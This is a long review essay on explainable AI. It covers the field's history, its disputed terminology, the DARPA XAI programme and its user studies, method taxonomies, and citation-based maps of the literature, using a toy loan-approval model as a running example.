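# Explainable AI as a movement: how its literature is organised and where its approaches disagree

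## What explainable AI is, and why some call it a movement

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the usual name for work that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It includes mathematical methods that score each input's influence on a prediction, models simple enough for a person to read, experiments on what users take away from an explanation, and legal argument about what a bank owes an applicant rejected by its software. The people who do this work share much of their vocabulary, but it is less clear whether they share a research agenda.

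An early survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), described XAI more as a movement, a collection of initiatives started out of concern about opaque systems, than as a concept with a technical definition. Its abstract also calls XAI a research field, so Adadi and Berrada evidently saw no contradiction, and the remark may concern the term more than the research. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical work on how AI systems can have meaningful content, also refers to the "Explainable AI Movement" and adds that it is unclear what explicability and interpretability are. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a study of XAI in education, collected fifteen definitions from published articles. The definitions disagree about what kind of thing XAI is: some make it a set of methods, others a field of research, a type of AI or an approach to building models, and one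 a movement.

### An old problem with a newer name

*Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping* dates the term "explainable AI" to 2004, when van Lent and colleagues used it to describe the architecture and reasoning of a US Army training system. *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* traces the ambition back to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language and so be transparent from the start. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component that could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. The researcher William Swartout built a system that justified the behaviour of another medical program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor.

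Those explanations were easy to produce because MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules that people have written down. Displaying the rules it had used largely explained its conclusion. A neural network has no such list of rules to display, because it learns numerical weights from examples and combines a great many of them to produce its output. Researchers began trying to make network decisions transparent in the mid-1990s, but the 2004 label caught on only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its XAI programme, as *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) notes. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, found the same shift in the vocabulary of published papers. The use of "explainable AI" and related terms grew suddenly from 2016, and they gradually displaced "interpretability",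 which had been the prevailing word.

### One loan and the terms for explaining it

A very small lending model illustrates the basic terms. Its inputs are three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: steady income (I), savings (S), and a guarantor who would repay the loan if the applicant could not (G). It approves anyone who has a steady income and also has savings or a guarantor, and it refuses everyone else. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the output is I × (S + G − S × G).

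| Steady income | Savings | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse (our applicant) |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Suppose that all eight combinations are equally likely. The model then approves three applicants in eight, so someone the bank knows nothing about yet has a 3/8 chance of approval. Our applicant has savings only. The model refuses her, and she asks why. Real credit models have many more inputs, which tend to be correlated, unlike these three. But with this toy model, anyone can check an explanation against the full table.

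The rule as written is an interpretable model, meaning one designed to be simple enough for a person to follow its own decision logic. A large neural network could give the same eight answers, but the applicant, the loan officer and possibly the programmers would then face a black box, meaning they could see the inputs and outputs but could not follow how one led to the other. How opaque a model is depends partly on who is looking at it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define opacity relative to an audience and separate developers, subject experts and ordinary users. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat it as a spectrum of understanding, where a person's position depends on the explanation and their background knowledge.

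A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. Afroogh and colleagues argue that such an explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If the explaining model matched the original completely, people could understand the original through it, and the original would no longer be a black box. This argument is strong against a simplified copy of a whole model but much weaker against a statement about one case. For example, "The model would have approved you if you had a steady income" can be exactly true of a refused applicant, and the bank can confirm it by submitting the changed form, whatever the network looks like inside.

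That statement is a local explanation, since it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that nobody without a steady income gets a loan. Surveys call this distinction scope. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, list it among the dimensions that earlier reviews used to sort explanations. Another of these dimensions is the type of question that an explanation answers. "Why did the model refuse me?" and "How do I get approval?" are different questions, and a good answer to one may be of little use for the other.

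Methods also differ in the access they need. Some, which the literature calls model-agnostic, need only a model's inputs and outputs. Others use the weights of a network or the activity of its units. A clerk could learn everything about the lending model's behaviour by submitting all eight forms, without looking inside it. A model with thirty yes-or-no inputs would have more than a billion forms, so practical model-agnostic methods try only a sample, and their results can depend on which forms it contains.

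Two more terms, faithfulness and plausibility, matter for nearly every dispute in the literature. Faithfulness is how far an explanation agrees with what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that the model refused her because she had no guarantor. She may well believe it, because lenders do ask for guarantors. But the table shows that the model would still refuse her if she had savings and a guarantor but no steady income. A questionnaire about her satisfaction with the explanation would not catch the error. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, warn that people's liking for simple descriptions can lead researchers to build persuasive systems when they meant to build transparent ones. The survey *Explainable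 AI (XAI)* (2021) raises the same worry about users, who may conclude that an untrustworthy system deserves their trust.

### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

The literature does not use its two central words, "interpretability" and "explainability", consistently. Many authors treat them as synonyms. Others treat them almost as opposites, calling a model interpretable if people can understand it directly and using "explainability" for something added to a model that they can't. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, link explainability to post hoc methods in this way, although they define explainable AI itself broadly, in terms of what a given audience finds clear. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin bases her argument against explaining black boxes on a similar contrast.

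Other sources draw the distinction differently. A 2020 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC ties interpretability to understanding how the underlying technology works, and explainability to understanding how a system arrived at a given result, which is closer to the difference between global and local explanations. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add the term "explicability" for making a model's properties open to inspection, and use "explainability" only when a human can also understand the results of that inspection. Afroogh and colleagues have even found the terms combined, as "interpretable explanations" and "explainable interpretations".

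This confusion over terms affects both literature searches and judgements of the whole field. Gerlings and colleagues searched the databases for "xAI", "explainable AI" and "explainable artificial intelligence" but left out "interpretable", partly because the terminology had shifted and partly because they associated interpretation with technical ways of extracting information. Their reasons are sensible, but such a search will miss research described only as "interpretable". Afroogh and colleagues restrict XAI to post hoc explanation, so by their definition a bank that replaces its neural network with the readable lending rule has abandoned XAI. The same change would be a good example of XAI under a wider definition that includes any effort to make AI outputs understandable.

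In that wide sense, these are the main families of work:

- Interpretable models, such as the lending rule or a short decision tree, let people read the decision logic directly.
- Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction.
- A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a black box, either near one input or everywhere.
- An example-based explanation points to cases, such as training examples or typical instances, instead of features.
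- A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input, usually the closest one, for which the model would have decided differently.
- A concept-based explanation uses human-recognisable ideas that researchers find in a model's internal states.
- Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

These methods produce different kinds of results, such as a list of scores, a past case or a changed application form. It is much harder to tell whether two of these contradict each other than whether two measurements of the same table do. Anyone who wants to compare them must first decide what all of them should get right.

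### What would make it one agenda

XAI would be a single agenda only if its researchers shared an object of study, a goal and a test of success. They could still use different methods. Cancer researchers, for example, work with surgery, drugs and radiation, but they settle many arguments by finding out which patients live longer.

The object of an explanation is whatever it is about, which might be the computation inside the model or only the pattern of its inputs and outputs. Some people who ask for an explanation want to know about the world instead, such as why applicants without a steady income fail to repay. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in XAI generally means an account of how a model works. Because the word can mean either, a loan officer could easily mistake such an account for one about borrowers.

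The same authors find no agreement on whom XAI is for or what it should achieve. Some projects seek the trust of end users, some help developers find faults, and others try to satisfy regulators who want accountability. In the case of the refused loan, the applicant might want to know what to change, the developer whether the model uses savings as intended, and the regulator whether the rule is lawful. These aims are compatible, but a method that serves one well may not serve the others.

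A test of success is a result that would make a researcher give up a method. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers commonly divide evaluations of explanations into metrics that a computer can calculate without human subjects and studies that ask or observe people. A method can do well on one kind and badly on the other. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* criticises much XAI research for pursuing technical solutions without asking what a good explanation is. Berkouk and colleagues compare XAI with research on algorithmic fairness, where proofs that certain goals cannot all hold at once have shaped the questions that people ask. XAI also has theoretical results about the limits of popular methods, but Berkouk and colleagues judge that these have had little influence on practice.

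A movement needs only a shared concern and enough common language for the people who hold it to recognise one another. In XAI, the concern is that opaque systems affect people who cannot find out why. Berkouk and colleagues, who write for the French data protection authority CNIL, come close to this picture when they describe XAI as a space that responds to outside demands such as regulation, user acceptance and social responsibility, more than as a field with a clearly bounded scientific question of its own. They hypothesise that this is because XAI serves as a "frontier space" that absorbs criticism of AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), which sets out open problems for researchers from several disciplines, calls itself a manifesto. A manifesto suits a movement, although a list of common problems could also be the start of a research agenda.

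Of the three requirements, the test probably matters most. Applicants, developers and regulators could each receive a different explanation of the same refusal, and the people producing those explanations would still belong to one science if they all accepted the same ways of being proved wrong. Explainable AI could also be several sciences, each with its own object and tests, under a name that funders, journals and lawmakers find convenient. If the sciences share only the concern, an explanation that fails the test in one can still count as a success in another, and researchers in neither have to respond to the other's result.

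## The DARPA programme of 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA funded twelve teams to work on XAI with the same stated goal and, at first, a common plan for testing their results. The call for proposals, dated 10 August 2016, gave the goal as machine-learning techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output in their work, such as an intelligence analyst choosing which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. Because their trust had to be appropriate, an analyst who accepted every recommendation, including false alarms, would fall short of the goal, as would one who ignored them all.

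DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were often the hardest to explain, and it wanted a range of options for trading accuracy against explainability. The call described three strategies. "Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to produce explanations. "Interpretable models" covers methods such as rule lists, and "model induction" covers surrogates and other methods that treat the original model as a black box. DARPA also included interface design and the psychology of explanation in the programme, and urged machine-learning researchers to build systems jointly with specialists in human-computer interaction. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in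 psychology.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that the programme made post hoc methods mainstream and left inherently interpretable models as an afterthought. If so, the outcome departed from the plan in the call, which included interpretable models among three strategies worth funding.

Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems that combined a model with an interface for explaining it. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA set two problem areas. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from video, text and other data for an analyst. In autonomy, a system such as a simulated drone learns how to act, and an operator has to decide which missions to give it. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on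 both. Their methods varied widely. A Rutgers team selected the training examples that would best teach a user how a model decides, while Charles River Analytics experimented on networks to build causal models of what influenced their output.

Under the original plan, each team would spend 18 months on test problems of its own choosing, then 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator. DARPA dropped the common problems during the programme because it decided it would learn more from a variety of approaches across many domains. The evaluators instead scored the design of each team's user studies, including the task, the participants and the analysis. These scores measured how sound each experiment was, so they could not show whether the Rutgers examples explained a model better than the causal accounts from Charles River. DARPA had also wanted a computational model that would predict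 how effective an explanation would be, but the IHMC team got only as far as descriptive models of the explanation process.

### How explanation should work

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents the IHMC account as a hypothesis that a good explanation satisfies the user and helps her form a good mental model, or understanding, of the AI system. That understanding should then lead her to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Gunning and Aha describe a slightly different order, in which the user's performance also contributes to her trust. In either version, a study has to measure satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance separately.

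| Step | How researchers measure it | Example with the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Independent researchers apply a checklist | Judges who did not build the system rate the explanation's clarity |
| Satisfaction | Users fill in a rating scale | A loan officer rates how complete and useful the explanation seems |
| Mental model | Users predict outputs, draw diagrams or describe the system in their own words | The officer predicts the decision on forms she has not seen |
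| Trust and reliance | Users answer questions about trust, ideally several times | The officer reports when she would follow the model's advice |
| Joint performance | Researchers record the success and speed of user and system together | The bank checks how often the officer, with the model's help, makes a sound loan |

The satisfaction scale measures how well users feel they understand. To test it, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of technologies such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few volunteers. The bad explanations contained some errors, but they were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details. The test therefore can't show whether people would mark down a fluent, well-organised explanation that was wrong.

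Good prose alone is less likely to produce good results on a prediction task, but Hoffman and colleagues do not consider such a task sufficient either. They cite an earlier study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring mental models in more than one way and testing the link between understanding and performance instead of assuming it. They also warn that an explanation can reinforce a flawed mental model, for example by giving users so much detail that they stop asking questions.

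### What the user studies found

Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the programme's experiments. Participants used the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations or with none, or they used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. The state-of-the-art system provides a baseline for task performance, since a new model might produce good explanations and still perform the task worse.

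About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to a 2021 presentation by Matt Turek, then the programme's manager. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

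These are general lessons without effect sizes, drawn from studies of different systems and tasks, so the 12,700 participants do not amount to one large experiment. The individual results that Turek described also concern different kinds of success. In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists who saw example-based explanations from a system that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. This is good evidence about how well they understood the algorithm, but it does not show that they diagnosed more patients correctly.

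A Carnegie Mellon tool helped people detect "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears. People using it outperformed the automated detection systems available in September 2020. Researchers at Berkeley used an explanation technique to check whether a classifier was relying on the right parts of an image, and raised its accuracy on a set of bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%, a gain that did not depend on any user understanding the classifier.

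Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is hard to reconcile with experiments on simple models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone received equivalent predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its internal workings or did not. Those who saw the workings of a two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

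The two findings can both be true. Showing someone all the weights in a pricing formula is different from pointing out why one prediction looks odd, and Turek's own list includes the burden of mental effort. Even so, the apartment experiments are a serious problem for the IHMC hypothesis, because participants formed a better mental model, as measured by prediction, one of the standard measures, without the expected gains in trust and performance.

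Confidence was not a reliable sign of better decisions either. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on a simplified stand-in for a real task, in which popular XAI methods highlighted information for participants. Most of those who saw the highlights believed they helped, but their decisions were statistically worse. By contrast, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* summarises three studies of AI-assisted mushroom hunting, where a mistaken identification can be dangerous. Visual explanations led to more adequate trust and, through that, to more correct decisions, as the IHMC team would have hoped.

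*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from about five years of leading conferences. Explanations generally improved people's sense that they understood a model. Results were mixed for objective understanding, which researchers test with tasks such as predicting the model's output, and for trust, where about half of the studies did not find a positive effect. The review lists 31 papers that measured trust but only 20 that measured how well people and AI performed together, although better performance was one of the main benefits DARPA hoped for. With results this mixed, nobody can assume that an explanation will improve decisions on a new task without running a trial.

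### Seven kinds of explanation

The results may have been weak because the systems did not explain very much. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) presents the Explanation Scorecard, a seven-level scale for what a system offers its users. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the analysis started from 165 articles and kept 34 systems, published between 2019 and 2021, that generated explanations. The lending model can illustrate each level.

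| Category | What a loan officer might receive |
|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | A mark beside "no steady income" on the form |
| 2. Successes | Past applicants whom the model judged correctly |
| 3. Failures | Past applicants whom it judged wrongly |
| 4. The AI's reasoning | The rule that combines income, savings and a guarantor |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | The reason for a mistake, such as a temporary job that the form recorded as steady income |
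| 6. Exploration | A screen where she can change the answers and watch the decision |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A system that she can correct and that adjusts in response |

Most of the 34 systems were at the lower levels or offered no interaction. The seventh category, which Hoffman and colleagues consider the most helpful for making sense of an AI system, was the least used. Their view agrees with Rong and colleagues' finding that interactivity had positive effects, and with Turek's report that letting users advise a self-driving system increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

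However, the scorecard measures what a system provides, and its scale assumes the ranking of the levels. Sorting 34 systems into categories can't show that users of a level-seven system learn more than users of a level-four one. For the three-feature lending rule, the level-seven users might well learn less, because the rule fits in one sentence and an officer who has read it has little left to explore.

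Afroogh and colleagues take the analysis as support for their wider view that XAI should have verified the outputs of black boxes or built interpretable models, rather than trying to explain black boxes. The evidence fits a more modest conclusion at least as well. If most systems offer shallow explanations, researchers could build systems that offer better explanations, and the Scorecard paper recommends that developers use the Scorecard for this purpose.

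### Helpful explanations and true ones

The scorecard, like the rest of the IHMC work, rates explanations by what they do for a person. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, an influential 2019 paper by the computer scientist Tim Miller, argued for this approach and said that XAI should learn from social science research on how people explain things to one another. In Gerlings and colleagues' summary, Miller's account has a cognitive part, in which the explainer identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them, and a social part, in which the explainer passes that knowledge to the listener as they interact. Miller stressed that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Our applicant may ask why the bank refused her when it approved a neighbour who also had savings. The useful answer is that the neighbour has a steady income. A complete account of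 how the model treats guarantors would be accurate but wouldn't answer her question.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". On that view, nobody can tell whether a list of feature scores explains anything without knowing who will read it and what that reader wants to do. Many machine-learning researchers instead judge an explanation by its faithfulness to the model, often with automated measures. Rong and colleagues point out that these measures are cheaper than experiments with people, but can be hard to compare with one another and may not reflect what people prefer.

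Judging explanations only by their effect on people is a problem because a false explanation can have a good effect. Under model induction, DARPA's call suggested that researchers might use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such a story could satisfy an analyst, and even help her on many cases, without describing anything the model does.

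Suppose the bank tells our applicant that the model approves anyone with a steady income. That is false, because the model also requires savings or a guarantor. But she already has savings, so if she finds a steady job and applies again, she will get the loan. The explanation has helped her reach her goal. It would also do well in a prediction test, since the false rule gives the right answer for seven of the eight possible applicants. It is wrong only for an applicant who has a steady income but neither savings nor a guarantor. Someone with none of the three could follow the bank's advice, take a steady job and still be refused.

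A pragmatist might accept the false rule anyway. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a sceptical blog post, concedes that even meaningless explanations might have some value if they helped people make better decisions. Relying on them is reasonable when people face the same kind of case repeatedly and someone checks the results. It is riskier when conditions change, because the record of good decisions came from the old cases and the explanation does not show whether the rule will work for new ones.

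A later post on the same blog, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, sets a stricter condition. Anyone who proposes an explanation method should name the task it improves and give a model of how people would use the explanation, from which it can be shown that the method helps. The bank's false rule would meet this condition if the task were to advise refused applicants who already have savings, but not if it were to show a regulator how the bank treats people who have a steady job and nothing else.

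## How the papers cluster

In 2021, the year DARPA's programme ended, at least six papers offered a taxonomy of XAI methods, according to *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022). A taxonomy can help people choose a method, but it is also a claim that the field's methods differ in a few known ways. Other researchers have mapped the literature by grouping papers according to their references, keywords or stated aims. The resulting maps differ in how many parts XAI has and which of them are large. Some of these differences reflect the research itself, and others come from choices about databases and search terms.

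### Taxonomies made by hand

Most taxonomies sort methods by stage (an interpretable model or a post hoc method), scope (local or global) and access (inputs and outputs only, or the model's internals too). Many also sort by the form of the output, such as scores, rules or past cases. Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that stage, scope and access were the only distinctions they had in common.

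In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the existing schemes. They collected the properties that more than 70 surveys used to describe methods and matched up the many synonyms. For example, a method that needs only inputs and outputs could be called "model-agnostic", "pedagogical" or "black-box", depending on the author. They arranged the result under three headings (the problem, the component that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging it) and illustrated it with more than 50 methods.

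The table below places four methods on the usual axes, on the assumption that the bank has replaced its lending rule with a neural network that gives the same eight answers. One of the four, the popular method LIME, fits a simple linear model to a black box's outputs near one input.

| Method | Stage | Scope | Access | Output for the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post hoc | Local | Inputs and outputs | Scores for income, savings and guarantor |
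| Global surrogate | Post hoc | Global | Usually inputs and outputs | A short decision tree that imitates the network |
| Prototype | Either | Either | Depends on the method | A typical refused applicant |
| Counterfactual | Post hoc | Local | Often inputs and outputs | Her own form with "steady income" changed to yes |

Prototypes are the hardest to place, because the word describes only what the user sees. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, compares parts of a picture with typical image patches as it makes each prediction. Feature visualisation works on a trained network and generates an image that strongly activates some part of it, without depending on a particular input. Schwalbe and Finzel list feature visualisation under prototypes but put ProtoPNet under explanations by example, despite its name.

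Authors also classify the same method differently. In Speith's comparison, Belle and Papantonis treat a counterfactual as a local explanation, while McDermid and colleagues treat it as an example-based one. Speith's own taxonomy puts it under feature relevance, and Schwalbe and Finzel give counterfactual and other contrastive explanations their own category. Each label describes a real feature of the method. For the refused applicant, "The model would have approved you if you had a steady income" is local because it concerns only her case, example-based because it describes an imaginary applicant, and about feature relevance because it shows that income mattered.

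Taxonomies also label LIME inconsistently. In Speith's comparison, some class it as a surrogate, one as "explanation by simplification" and another as feature importance. The first two labels mean much the same thing, though a newcomer couldn't know that. The third is a real alternative, because LIME fits a linear surrogate and then uses its weights as feature scores. Schwalbe and Finzel call LIME a "corner case" because the surrogate could serve as an explanation in its own right.

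Speith is most critical of schemes that treat simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as mutually exclusive categories, since LIME could plausibly belong to all four. He proposes treating such properties as separate dimensions and letting a method have more than one value on some of them. He would also like a searchable database of methods, and decision trees to help people choose among them.

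Adding dimensions would not settle how to class every method. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both score the inputs of a neural network. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a method that alters inputs and Integrated Gradients as one that uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. Samek and Müller class them the other way round. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path between two inputs, so one author can class it by its gradients and another by the changing input. Sokol and Flach proposed more than 30 dimensions, but Speith objects that a list that long no longer gives an overview.

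Someone with a different purpose may want different axes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations by the part of an analysis they concern: the data, the set-up, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, or communication with the user. It also lists 112 questions that users might ask, to show what current tools leave out. LIME, the global surrogate and the counterfactual all belong under the model's output, as does most existing XAI, according to the paper. The distinctions that fill other taxonomies matter little at this level, but the scheme covers a bank's decision about which past loans to learn from, which those taxonomies mostly ignore.

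### Maps made from citations and keywords

Citations are better evidence of who responds to whom than a taxonomy, which can group methods whose inventors have never read each other's work. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) assembled 5,199 papers in December 2022 using Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. He began with 3,101 papers whose title or abstract matched at least two keywords from a list that included "xai", "interpretability" and "saliency". He added 766 from other researchers' reading lists and picked out 648 by hand from the 2,000 works that these papers cited most. An automatic search through references and citations added another 709, and he then removed 25 papers that had been included by mistake.

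In a random sample of 100 papers from the keyword search, 99 were relevant. The search therefore rarely picked up irrelevant papers, but this check doesn't measure how many relevant ones it missed. Jacovi warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and authors who use his keywords.

Even so, he found signs of a more mixed literature. The share of papers with authors from at least two fields has grown, and growth outside computer science was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Citations between fields tend to run mostly one way, however. XAI papers in computer science cite those in psychology more often than the reverse, while medical XAI papers cite computer science far more than computer scientists cite them. When computer scientists working on XAI cite legal scholarship, 44.4% of the citations go to one paper, *Accountable Algorithms*. The percentages in Jacovi's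 list are consistent with a total of only 54 such citations, so the main finding may be that these researchers rarely cite law.

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from Jacovi's collection and added every paper that had a citation link to more than one paper in it. This gave them a network of 20,604 papers from 1889 to 2023, with 306,668 citations between them. They used an algorithm to find research areas, which are groups of papers densely linked by citations, and followed these areas from year to year. They found 435 areas, with a median size of 50 papers. By 2023, 163 had dissolved, which can be a sign of success. Early statistical research on regression models, for example, dissolved as an area because so many papers on other topics cited it.

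Cunningham and Greene measured contact between two areas by calculating how likely a paper in one was to have a citation link with a paper in the other. They identified statistics, psychology and parts of computer science as the foundations of XAI because research in these subjects had connected the network between 2000 and 2010. Recent areas cite this older work only to a limited extent, and recent computer vision areas rely more on topics that became central after 2010. Within fairness research, an area on discrimination cites the methodological foundations more than areas on hate speech and gender bias do.

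Cunningham and Greene call the five most isolated areas silos: feature selection, click prediction, soil and water emissions, COVID-19 diagnosis from chest images, and clinical prediction models. They think this isolation does practical harm. One review they cite found that none of the computer-vision systems for detecting COVID-19 was clinically viable, because of methodological flaws. In an atmospheric science study, correlated inputs led to explanations that did not fit the known physical processes.

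Two examples can't show that isolation caused these problems, and some of the silos may have a simpler origin. About three quarters of the network comes from outside Jacovi's collection. A group of papers on nitrous oxide emissions could be there because a few XAI papers cited them for background, and soil scientists have little reason to follow research on explanation methods.

Cunningham and Greene's analysis of gaps partly allows for differences in subject. They used the similarity of two areas' texts and citation patterns to predict how often the areas would cite each other, then looked for pairs that fell well short. Research on counterfactual explanations had far fewer links than predicted to several areas of computer vision, including the analysis of brain scans. Two areas that both studied medical images also had less contact than their content suggested. A shortfall is not always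 a missed opportunity, though. Changing "no steady income" to "steady income" gives our applicant a clear explanation, but the smallest change to a brain scan that alters a diagnosis may be much less informative to a doctor, and imaging researchers may have had good reasons to prefer other methods.

In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) compared what papers cite with what they are about. They used Scopus, a database of academic publications, to find 3,628 English-language journal articles from 2017 to 2025 with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. The 3,488 articles with usable references and keywords formed 22 groups by shared references and 29 by topic, based on their keywords.

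Similarity in references was almost unrelated to similarity in topics. Among pairs of articles that were close neighbours by references, topics or both, only 2.3% were close by both. Across random pairs, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The same method gave 0.17 for a collection of management studies and 0.08 for research on disinformation.

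The reference groups mostly follow types of model and explanation technique. The largest, with 475 articles, draws on surveys, conceptual papers and social science. Others draw on visual explanations for image networks, on models that combine many decision trees, or on LIME and its main rival, SHAP. The topic groups are more often applications, such as cybersecurity, remote sensing or COVID-19. Articles that share a technical background are spread across several topics. For example, visual explanation methods appear in research on both brain tumours and plant diseases. The large conceptual group has only one link that passed all the researchers' checks, to the topic of explainability itself. This suggests that discussions of what an explanation should be have contributed little to the use of XAI in hospitals, farms and banks, although people who apply a method may know that literature without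 citing much of it.

### How firm the boundaries are

The algorithm that Aria and colleagues used processes the articles in random order, and a different order can produce different groups. To see how much this mattered, they compared single runs using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings put the same pairs of articles together, after allowing for chance.

Suppose one run sorts six papers into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another sorts them into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, so that only C has moved. Six papers make 15 pairs. Both runs put the same 4 pairs together and keep the same 6 pairs apart, so they agree on 10 pairs, and the plain Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

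Some of that agreement would happen by luck. With these totals, one would expect 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 pairs to be together in both runs by chance. The formula takes the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, as the maximum. The adjusted index is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the maximum minus the expected number:

(4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that agree no more than chance would predict score about 0.

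For the XAI articles, single runs agreed at 0.55 on the reference groups and 0.45 on the topic groups. The index can be much lower than the share of articles that stay in place; in the example, five papers out of six kept their place and it was only 0.32. Both values for the XAI articles are well above chance, so the algorithm keeps finding much of the same structure. But they are also well below 1, so many pairs of articles are together in one run and apart in the next, even with the same data and settings. Aria and colleagues report a consensus of 20 runs. This gives a single answer, but an article on the border between two groups still doesn't clearly belong to either.

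Other choices matter as much or more. The main analysis linked each article to the 10 most similar articles. The researchers also tried 5 and 20, and the average agreement among the three versions was 0.39 for references and 0.31 for topics. Only 20 of the 50 links between a reference group and a topic group appeared in every version. Cleaning the data had the largest effect. Scopus often records the same cited work in several forms, and merging these variants reduced the number of reference groups from 30 to 22. Agreement between the groups before and after merging was only 0.09.

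It is therefore safer to read XAI as dense regions around certain techniques, with many articles in between, than as 22 schools. Other fields also have soft boundaries. Single runs on the management studies agreed at 0.74 for references and 0.45 for topics, and those on disinformation at 0.53 and 0.41. XAI stands out for the weak connection between what authors cite and what they write about, although the three collections come from different databases and are not perfectly comparable.

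### What conference papers claim to do

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer questions about each paper. They covered three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024, and their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They first selected papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". The model then checked whether each paper was mainly about explaining machine-learning models, which left 617. It answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of these, such as whether the authors claimed to have run a user study. The researchers did not ask it to judge the quality of the work.

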